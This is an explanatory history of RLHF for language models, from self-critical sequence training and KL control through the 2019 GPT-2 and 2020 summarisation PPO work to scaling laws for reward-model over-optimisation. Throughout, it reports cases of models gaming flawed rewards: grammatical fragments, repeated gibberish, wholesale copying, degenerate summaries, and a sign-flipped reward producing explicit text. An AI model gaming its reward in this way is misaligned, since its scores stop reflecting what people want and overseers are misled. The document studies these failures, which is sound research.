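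Other researchers worked on the baseline. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a full critic to predict the value of each word, and let it read the reference translation. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) at IBM used no critic. Their baseline was the score of the caption the model produces when it always chooses the most likely next word. If a sampled caption scores 1.1 and this "greedy" caption scores 0.9, every word of the sample gets an advantage of 0.2. The method, which predates PPO, raised the best result on a standard captioning test from 104.9 to 114.7. It became popular, and *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) reports that the greedy baseline worked better than a learned one.

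### Why higher scores did not mean better text

In 2016, Google found that reinforcement learning raised the BLEU scores of its translations but hardly changed how people rated them. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) gives three possible reasons: the raters saw only 500 examples, the gain was just 0.81 BLEU after the team combined several models, and BLEU may not measure what people value.

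A summarisation experiment at Salesforce was much clearer. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 news articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

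| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score produced the least readable summaries. One, about a Formula One race, included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference summary and has no penalty for bad grammar, so fragments can score as well as full sentences. Paulus and colleagues fixed this by adding the supervised loss to the reinforcement learning loss, so the model kept learning from human-written summaries while it was trained to raise its ROUGE score.

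Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries and found correlations of only 0.26 to 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For each of the 12 automatic metrics they tested, more than half of the summaries it rated as good were not good according to people. ROUGE is a reasonable way to rank whole systems, because its errors average out over many documents, but it is a poor reward for reinforcement learning, which scores one summary at a time.

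Researchers also questioned what the training did. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) pointed out that REINFORCE learns only from outputs the model samples, and a pretrained model rarely samples a word it gives a low probability. Training may therefore mostly make likely words likelier. Ahmadian and colleagues later saw this concentration of probability as a protection against destructive updates, but it also limits what a model can discover. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) tested the suspicion by varying how concentrated the output distribution was, and found that the gains in BLEU didn't depend on it.

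### KL control

Mixing in the supervised loss requires human-written examples for every task. KL control needs only the pretrained model. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, began with a network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered and repeated the same note too often. The team wrote a reward from rules of music theory, such as staying in key, but knew that the rules were incomplete. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the network, p, and trained the policy π to maximise

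E[ r(τ) ] / c − D_KL(π ‖ p)

where τ is a whole melody and c is a constant. Multiplying by c gives the expected reward minus c times the KL divergence, the same form that Stiennon and colleagues later used for summaries. For each note, the policy receives

r(s_t, a_t)/c + log p(a_t | s_t) − log π(a_t | s_t).

The second term favours notes that are common in real melodies. The third acts as an entropy bonus and favours variety.

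The best policy under this objective multiplies each melody's original probability by e^(r/c) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two melodies, with original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1. At c = 1, the second melody's probability rises to about 0.40, and at c = 0.5 to about 0.65. A melody that the original network would almost never produce needs a very large reward to become common.

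The optimiser was deep Q-learning, in three variants. Q-learning trains a network to predict Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s, and derives the policy from those predictions. The share of notes in excessive repetitions fell from 63 percent to almost zero, and listeners preferred the melodies from all three variants to the original network's. A version trained on the rules alone, with no link to the frozen copy, drifted away from real melodies. Its notes ended up with an average log-probability of −3.65 under the copy. That corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 38, the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions.

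KL control could not make up for a bad reward. In a second experiment, the team trained a network to write chemical formulas for possible drugs, and it exploited the reward by producing the one-letter molecule "N" or long chains of carbon. The team had to add penalties for both, and even then one of the drug-likeness measures in the reward fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to chatbots. The data were 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies from more than 40 different bots. The reward came mostly from users' reactions, such as positive sentiment, longer messages and laughter, but bots also earned some for asking questions. The team used Q-learning because it can learn from conversations that other models produced. A policy gradient method like PPO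 needs fresh samples from the current policy, which would have meant new conversations with people after every update.

Without KL control, the bot asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With KL control, it wrote plausible, cheerful English, and people's total rating across five qualities, each on a seven-point scale, rose from 11.9 to 14.0. Compared with the pretrained model, the KL-controlled bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users but didn't get better quality ratings, because the reward was too crude to improve the conversation.

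### Learned rewards for text

By 2019, researchers had a way to keep a model's language fluent, but they still needed a reward that reflected what people wanted. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, had used an advantage actor-critic method, from the same family as A2C, with simulated ratings that copied the noise and coarseness of human ones. Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on real human ratings of 2,500 summaries. The best version learned from pairs of summaries using the Bradley–Terry formula. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.51, and it didn't need a reference summary.

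The learned reward then replaced ROUGE in an existing summariser trained by an actor-critic method. The summariser's ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but its average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 out of 3, and people rated the new summary higher for 75 percent of the articles. The test was small, with three people judging summaries of 20 articles. A second summariser, which learns the value of partial summaries and picks whole sentences from the article, also received higher human ratings than two earlier systems when trained on the learned reward. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) later reported a similar pattern in translation, where training on a learned metric lowered BLEU but human judges found that the translations left out less of the original meaning.

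A learned reward also removes the main practical obstacle to using PPO on text, which is that a person would otherwise have to score each fresh sample from the current policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) combined a reward model trained on human choices with the KL penalty from Jaques's work, and used PPO to optimise the policy against this combined reward. Three of the researchers, Tom Brown, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2017 clip comparisons.

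## 2019: The first use of PPO on a pretrained language model

Ziegler and colleagues worked with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had built in 2019. It had almost five times as many parameters as OpenAI Five's network. They wanted to use human choices to steer its writing.

### Four tasks and their labels

Two of the tasks were about style. The model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and added 24 more, which had to be "positive and happy" in one task and "vividly descriptive" in the other. The other two tasks were to write summaries of up to 75 tokens, one for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and one for Reddit posts. For the style tasks, the team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on books. For the summaries, they only ended the text with "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that people put before a short summary, and let GPT-2 continue.

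The human judgments came through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A labeller saw one prompt with four continuations and picked the best. Offering four options instead of two made better use of the time spent reading the prompt. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new output layer, and it learned to minimise

loss = −log( e^(r_b) / (e^(r₀) + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃)) )

where b is the option the labeller picked. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. If the chosen continuation scores 1 and the others score 0, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.48, and the loss is 0.74. The team had also tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the samples changed during training.

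The labels were noisy. Two labellers picked the same continuation 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent of the time on Reddit summaries. Random guessing would give 25 percent. Two of the researchers agreed only about 60 percent of the time. Much of the noise therefore came from the difficulty of the question rather than careless work.

The team collected labels in two ways. In the offline version, people judged only samples from the original model, and the reward model then stayed fixed. In the online version, people kept judging samples from the current policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. The team collected three quarters of these additional labels by the halfway point.

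### What changed from game PPO

Ziegler and colleagues used PPO2, the version of PPO for graphics processors from the Baselines library. They did not explain why they chose PPO or compare it with another algorithm. It was an obvious candidate within the company, because OpenAI had said when it released its PPO code in 2017 that PPO was already its default reinforcement learning algorithm. Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, was an author of both the PPO paper and this one.

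Most of the numbers that control the algorithm came straight from the defaults in *ppo2.py*, the main source file:

| Setting | PPO2 default | GPT-2 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GAE's λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Epochs per batch | 4 | 4 |
| Minibatches per epoch | 4 | 1 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.000014 for style, 0.000007 for summaries |
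| Batch | 2,048 steps from each copy of the environment | 1,024 continuations or 512 summaries |

Each batch therefore gave four gradient steps instead of sixteen, and each step used a learning rate 21 to 42 times smaller than the default. A run of two million episodes, of one response each, took about 2,000 batches for the style tasks and 3,900 for the summary tasks.

The reward changed more than the settings did. The released code assigns the reward model's single score to the last token, so the earlier tokens depend on the critic, a small extra layer on the policy network that initially predicts zero everywhere.

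Keeping λ at 0.95 made the critic important, especially for long outputs. GAE gives less weight to the δ of more distant tokens, so the last token's δ (its reward plus the change in the critic's forecast) counts towards the first token's advantage with a weight of 0.31 in a 24-token continuation and only 0.02 in a 75-token summary. In a summary, the final score therefore affects the first token's advantage almost entirely through the critic's forecasts.

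### Two limits on the policy

The KL penalty from Jaques's work changed the reward to

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π_ref is the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty splits neatly across the tokens. Each token loses β times its own log-ratio, and the last token also receives the score. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this is still the usual arrangement in 2026.

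The policy now had two limits on how much it could change, each with a different purpose. Clipping discourages large changes from the policy at the start of each round, but that starting point moves every round. If a token becomes 20 percent more likely in each of four rounds, its probability roughly doubles, even though each change stays within the clipping range. Over 2,000 rounds, clipping alone would allow the policy to change by almost any amount.

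The KL penalty compares the policy with the same reference model throughout training, so the penalty grows as the policy drifts from that model. It doesn't stop a single bad update, because the program calculates it as part of the reward before the update begins. In 2017, OpenAI had presented clipping as an alternative to a different KL penalty, which penalized moving away from the previous round's policy.

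The penalty preserved variety and kept the text within the range where the reward model was reliable. In the style experiments, it was also part of the task, because the labellers judged only how happy or descriptive a continuation was, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

To test training without the KL penalty, the team trained a policy on an artificial reward from an Amazon review classifier that scored how positive a text was. The policy produced the same string for every prompt, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the classifier assigned it a 99.97 percent probability of being positive. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus produced different gibberish with the same score. An entropy bonus rewards varied output whether or not it is English. The KL penalty discourages nonsense because the reference model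 assigns it a tiny probability.

The original code rarely clipped probability ratios, at least early in training. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Hugging Face reran that code and found that it clipped about 0.5 percent of the ratios over the first two epochs. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.23. A reimplementation in PyTorch, another programming library, had ratios from 0.40 to 1.81 and clipped over four times as often. The difference arose because the two libraries handle a small constant differently in Adam, the standard method for setting the size of gradient steps. The original optimiser's steps were so small that few ratios moved far enough to be clipped. These results agree with what Ahmadian and colleagues later argued about PPO's safeguards, but they cover only the opening updates of one task.

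The two limits also need separate tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who were proposing a rival method with one main setting, complained that PPO's clipping ranges and KL settings must be carefully calibrated together. Even then, they saw occasional sudden drops in performance.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

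A fixed β does not fix how far the policy moves. The team found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β after each batch:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The clip function cuts this to 0.2, and β rises by 2 percent. Doubling β takes at least 35 batches, so one noisy measurement has little effect. The adaptive penalty in the 2017 PPO paper changed β much more abruptly.

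The KL targets were 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. At 10 nats over 24 tokens, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, a factor of about 1.5 per token. For summaries, the team used a constant β of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

The controller did not last. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a fixed β and notes that most recent implementations do the same.

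The position of the penalty has lasted better, for a mathematical reason. Inside the reward, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) multiplies ∇log π, which gives the correct gradient. Adding the log-ratio to the loss and differentiating it directly would give a gradient of just ∇log π for each sampled response. That gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so the penalty would add noise and, on average, no pull towards the reference model.

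Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested this in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), using mathematics problems and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared two estimators of the divergence, placing each in either the reward or the loss. The 2019 arrangement was the only one of the four with an unbiased gradient, and it trained stably. Training was unstable when the same log-ratio was in the loss. They used REINFORCE with fresh samples for each update, so the result applies only approximately to PPO. After PPO's first gradient step on a batch, the samples no longer come from the current policy, and none of the four arrangements is exactly unbiased.

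### A three-token reply

Suppose the policy writes a three-token reply, the reward model scores it 1.2, and β is 0.05. The log-ratios of the policy's token probabilities to the reference model's are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.7, so the policy was about 1.5 times as likely as the reference model to write the first token, slightly less likely to write the second, and about twice as likely to write the third.

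The rewards are then

- token 1: −0.05 × 0.4 = −0.02
- token 2: −0.05 × (−0.1) = 0.005
- token 3: 1.2 − 0.05 × 0.7 = 1.165

Suppose the critic's forecasts before each token are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, GAE is easiest to compute backwards from the last token, by adding 0.95 times the next token's advantage to each δ.

| Token | Reward | Forecast | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
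| 1 | −0.020 | 0.9 | −0.020 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.080 | 0.080 + 0.95 × 0.167 = 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.005 + 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.105 | 0.105 + 0.95 × 0.065 = 0.167 |
| 3 | 1.165 | 1.1 | 1.165 − 1.1 = 0.065 | 0.065 |

Without the penalty, the advantages would have been 0.285, 0.195 and 0.100. The penalty reduces the first two by about 15 percent and the third by 35 percent, because the policy has moved furthest from the reference model on the third token.

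These advantages go into the clipped objective. At the first gradient step on this batch, all three probability ratios equal 1. The third token is already twice as likely as under the reference model, but clipping doesn't account for that earlier drift.

The code also rescales the advantages in each minibatch to mean 0 and variance 1. For these three tokens alone, this would give about 1.15, 0.14 and −1.29, and the update would make the third token less likely even though its original advantage was positive. In a real run, the average covers hundreds of responses, so the update favors tokens that did better than the rest of the batch. The example's β, γ and λ are realistic, since they match the PPO defaults in the documentation for Swift, a library for training language models.

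### Style: good results from few labels

Before paying for human labels, the team tested the whole method with a simulated labeller that always chose the continuation the Amazon classifier scored highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a policy trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score.

Because the true reward was known in this test, the team could also estimate the best score any policy could reach at a given KL divergence. After two million episodes, PPO still scored well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. The main experiments also ran for two million episodes, so longer training would probably have increased the reward there too.

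For each style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough, fewer than the test had suggested. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the original model, which had no reinforcement learning, 88 percent of the time for sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness. In one prompt, three people approach a police counter where a senior constable is reading. The original model continued, "May we speak to the police officer, sir?" In one of the trained model's versions, the constable "smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased to see them".

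For sentiment, labellers also preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the Amazon classifier 77 percent of the time. The classifier of product reviews didn't capture everything people meant by a happy story. Raising the number of comparisons to 20,000 or collecting them online made almost no difference.

Each figure comes from a single training run, tested on 1,024 prompts with three labellers per prompt. These labellers came from the same pool as those whose choices had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues warned that success under these conditions shows that the policy learned what the labellers rewarded, which may not be what the researchers wanted. In the summaries, the two differed considerably.

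### Summaries that copied

For summaries, the team collected 60,000 labels per dataset online. They then compared the resulting policy with several alternatives, again with three labellers judging each of 1,024 texts.

| Alternative | Policy preferred, Reddit | Policy preferred, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 with supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 80% | 74% |
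| PPO with 60,000 offline labels | 64% | 65% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The policy beat human writers by a large margin but lost to a rule that copies the opening of the text. This happened because the policy was mostly copying too. It copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news, although nothing in its design favoured copying. When the team applied PPO after supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 6 and 30 percent.

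The copying was somewhat selective. The policy began 28 percent of its Reddit summaries and 78 percent of its news summaries with the first three words of the source. The rates fell to 0.2 percent for posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" and 1.4 percent for articles that opened with a short label and a colon. But GPT-2 also skipped these openings before fine-tuning, so the policy may have learned only to copy from training with the reward model.

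Part of the cause was the instructions, which told labellers to mark down summaries containing information missing from the source but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is almost always accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the policy's were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. The supervised model paraphrased more, but often swapped names or joined details that didn't belong together. GPT-2 copied occasionally from the start, labellers preferred those summaries, and PPO made copying more common.

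Labellers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They chose the first three sentences over the human version 97 percent of the time on Reddit and 89 percent on news. Some of the Reddit summaries were poor, since people had written them as throwaway lines at the end of a post (one reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic"). But the researchers judged the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so accuracy doesn't explain the preference. Checking for copied text takes much less time than checking whether a paraphrase is true, and OpenAI's post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), concludes that labellers wanted to work quickly and so picked whichever summary copied.

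PPO and the reward model worked as intended. The policy became very good at producing what was preferred in the labels, but the labellers had wrongly favoured copied text. A better optimiser would have copied at least as much. The KL penalty couldn't help, because a sentence copied from a news article is natural English.

The comparisons between versions of the policy are less reliable. On Reddit, the policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40 percent of the time against one trained on 30,000, which the team attributed to noise. Each version came from a single run, so the advantage of online over offline labels could also be partly chance.

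### What the team decided to change

The researchers blamed the weak summaries on poor data quality, which they thought online collection had made worse. Labels had to come back about 30 minutes after the policy produced a sample, which left little time to check them. By the time Scale AI identified an unreliable worker, some of that person's labels had often already been used to train the reward model. Online collection also made labelling, reward model training and PPO depend on one another, so a bug in any of them stopped all three. The team planned instead to collect labels in large batches, freeze the reward model while PPO ran, and then send out a new batch of samples for labelling.

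The team also tried to train the reward model and the policy as one network with two outputs. This would have saved computation, and the reward model might have improved along with the policy, making it harder to exploit. Several attempts failed because the reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy had two million episodes. To keep up with the policy, the reward model had to train on the same labels many times, which made it overfit. The team kept two separate networks of the same size, which adds to the memory and computation that PPO needs.

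The team thought that asking labellers to compare summaries was a poor way to question them. One summary may be accurate but miss the point, while another covers the point but gets a name wrong, and honest people weigh such faults differently. The team suggested asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it.

During one training run, a bug introduced while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because the policy would also have been rewarded for moving away from natural language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty within the reward, so the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language. The policy therefore learned to write fluent text that the labellers would rate as low as possible. Their instructions were to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so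 the policy soon wrote only those, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They proposed giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

### The public code

OpenAI released the code as lm-human-preferences in September 2019, with a licence that allows almost any use. According to the README in Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences*, an entry in an open-source software index, the release included programs for training a reward model and fine-tuning a policy against it, human labels, and some trained models. It left out the labelling tools and online data collection. The code worked only with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and OpenAI had tested training on a machine with eight graphics processors.

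*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes how one early user adapted the code to write folk tunes in a text notation. Training failed at first because of a rule meant for the style tasks. To get continuations that ended at a sentence break, the code gave a fixed reward of −1 to any sample without a full stop in the right place. The music had no full stops, so every tune scored −1 and the rewards gave the policy nothing to learn from. The user removed the rule, collected about 7,400 ratings, and then compared tunes blind. Those from the PPO-trained model won only 93 of 210 comparisons. The likely causes included too few ratings and a reward model that was easy to exploit.

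Four years after the release, Hugging Face's team matched the original learning curves for the style tasks almost exactly, even though some of OpenAI's data had been lost and they had to use similar texts instead. They could not do the same for summarization, where a run took almost four days. The reward went up, but the policy overfitted and they could not get it to copy sensibly from the source.

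## 2020–2022: Summarisation turns the method into a repeatable recipe

A year after the GPT-2 experiments, OpenAI returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and more careful labelling. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues kept the 2019 combination of a learned reward, PPO and a KL penalty. This time the policy beat human-written summaries without relying on copying. Measured by shared word pairs, it copied less from the posts than a model with no fine-tuning.

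### What changed from 2019

PPO now started from a supervised model, which also served as the reference model. To train such models, the team filtered a public collection of Reddit posts down to 123,169 whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, and fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to imitate those summaries. In 2019, policies that started from a supervised model had copied far less of the source text than those that didn't.

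The researchers collected labels in large batches, as they had planned after their trouble with online collection. Labellers compared pairs of summaries, and the team retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, froze it, and used PPO to train the policy against it. The next batch included samples from the new policy, so the labels still followed the policy, though more slowly than with online collection. This avoids the trouble Christiano and colleagues had when they collected comparisons only at the start.

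The team also worked much more closely with its labellers. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to hurry. The researchers trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held video calls and checked their agreement with researchers throughout the project. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, so most of the disagreement probably came from the difficulty of the task.

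The last change was to PPO itself. In 2019, the critic was a small extra layer on the policy network, so every correction to the critic also changed the parameters that produced the text. Early in training, the critic's forecasts are poor, and the large corrections they require can damage what the policy learned in pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own complete network, which also let them start it as a copy of the reward model, which could already tell good summaries from bad ones to some extent.

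"Learning to summarize from human feedback" compared PPO with separate policy and critic networks against PPO with a single shared network, and the separate networks reached a clearly higher reward. The comparison used reward-model scores, not human judgments, so it supports using a separate critic to optimise the reward but doesn't measure how much the summaries improved. The separate critic also took more memory. The policy, critic, reward model and reference model were all the same size, so the larger run involved four networks of 6.7 billion parameters each.

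| | 2019 summaries | 2020 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point | Mostly GPT-2 without fine-tuning | Supervised summariser |
| Labels | Up to 60,000 per dataset, mostly online | 64,832 comparisons, in batches |
| Summaries per label | 4 | 2 |
| Critic | Extra layer on the policy | Separate network, copied from the reward model |
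| Discount γ and GAE's λ | 1 and 0.95 | 1 and 0.95 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.03 for Reddit | 0.05 |
| Epochs per batch | 4 | 4 |
| Episodes | 2 million | 1 million |

None of this was a new algorithm. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer found very little novelty over Ziegler and colleagues' work and said the contribution was in the engineering. Another thought the results and dataset were significant enough to make up for the limited novelty. A third raised their score from 2 to 6 after reading the team's response.

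The reviewers also asked whether anyone had tested the claim that collecting labels in batches works better than collecting them online, and nobody had. The team had changed the labels, the starting point, the model size and the critic together, so no one can say with confidence how much each change contributed to the improvement over 2019.

### What people preferred

Labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy's summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model about ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries were preferred about 70 percent of the time. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later reproduced this improvement with model size using openly available models.

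Some of the gain came from longer summaries, which labellers tended to prefer. The policies learned to write nearly as much as the limit allowed. After the team adjusted for length, the larger policy's win rate fell from 70 to about 65 percent.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the post's important points, and overall quality. The PPO policies beat the supervised models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger policy's summaries scored 7 for overall quality 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 percent for summaries written by Reddit users. The Reddit summaries were a weak standard, as their low score shows, and Stiennon and colleagues did not claim that their policy wrote as well as a careful person could.

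The policies also summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles, though all their human feedback and PPO training had been on Reddit posts. The larger policy scored almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, with summaries about half as long. But a NeurIPS reviewer noticed that copying an article's first three sentences scored half a point to a point higher on the seven-point scale. The same baseline had also beaten the 2019 policy.

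The reward model had learned a good deal about content. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 percent of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, other people preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time. Because PPO trains the policy to increase the reward model's score, it trains the policy on these errors too.

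### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues measured how far they could optimise the policy before those errors made its summaries worse. They trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, weakening the KL penalty to allow more optimisation. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, the reward model kept predicting improvement, but people's preference for the summaries levelled off and then fell. At the strongest optimisation, a KL divergence of about 250 nats, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is called over-optimisation, where raising the reward model's score further makes the output worse.

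One of the posts came from a 28-year-old man who asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The supervised model and the moderately trained policy both wrote readable summaries of his question. The over-optimised policy wrote that he "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and ended with a rude plea for a change of "policy". Its summaries of quite different posts ended similarly. Such text would have been rare in the labelled comparisons, so the reward model had never learned to score it low.

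This effect can occur without PPO. Best-of-N, a much simpler way to use a reward model, samples N responses from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare rewards, sampling up to 2,048 summaries per post. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they chose summaries by ROUGE than when they chose by their reward model.

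### How far best-of-N moves

Best-of-N changes the distribution of responses, and an exact formula gives the resulting KL divergence from the original model. Let u be the probability that a response sampled from the model scores lower than a given response. For a single sample, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For a response to win among N, the other N − 1 samples must all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N samples could be the winner. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the response's original probability by N u^(N−1).

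The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning responses:

D_KL = log N + (N − 1) E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/N among winners. The formula assumes that ties are rare.

At N = 64, this gives 4.16 − 0.98 ≈ 3.2 nats. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO policy was 14 nats from its supervised starting point. To move that far, best-of-N would have to choose from about 3.3 million summaries of each post.

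PPO moved further from the starting model than best-of-N did to reach the same average reward, but labellers found their summaries about equally good. Much of PPO's extra movement therefore seems not to have improved quality. A policy can change its phrasing in ways that barely affect the reward but still increase the KL divergence. Best-of-N only selects the highest-scoring sample, so all its divergence comes from favouring higher rewards.

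The two methods differ in when they use computation. Fine-tuning the larger policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days (320 graphics processors running for one day), but the trained policy then needed only one sample per post. Best-of-64 needs no such training but has to generate and score 64 summaries for each post. OpenAI soon compared the two methods on question answering in its WebGPT project.

### How over-optimisation grows

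Two years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in much more detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. John Schulman had led the work on TRPO and PPO. Human labels for all the measurements the team wanted would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team held back a tenth of these and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

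The results fit two simple formulas. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the average gold score of the starting model set to 0,

best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

PPO: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL coefficient. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for PPO. Best-of-N has lost its whole gain by the time the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, and PPO by the time it reaches e², or about 7.4, times that value.

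Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted new results well up to N = 60,000. The PPO formula is less certain, and it can't be right at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

They explain the two constants by two kinds of error in the proxy. The first is ordinary noise. If a proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, about half of any improvement in the proxy is real. This noise makes the gains smaller than they look, but it never makes the gold score fall. They think the decline comes from the second kind of error, which arises on text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

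Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than a smaller one and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The team tried only these two sizes.

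For a given KL divergence, PPO produced less improvement and less over-optimisation than best-of-N. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-N's gold score, but its gold score then peaked higher. This is some evidence that PPO can produce a larger improvement than best-of-N with the same reward model, if training stops at the right time.

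Their most surprising result was that runs with different KL penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on that curve, as stopping the run sooner would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score to match. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO runs.

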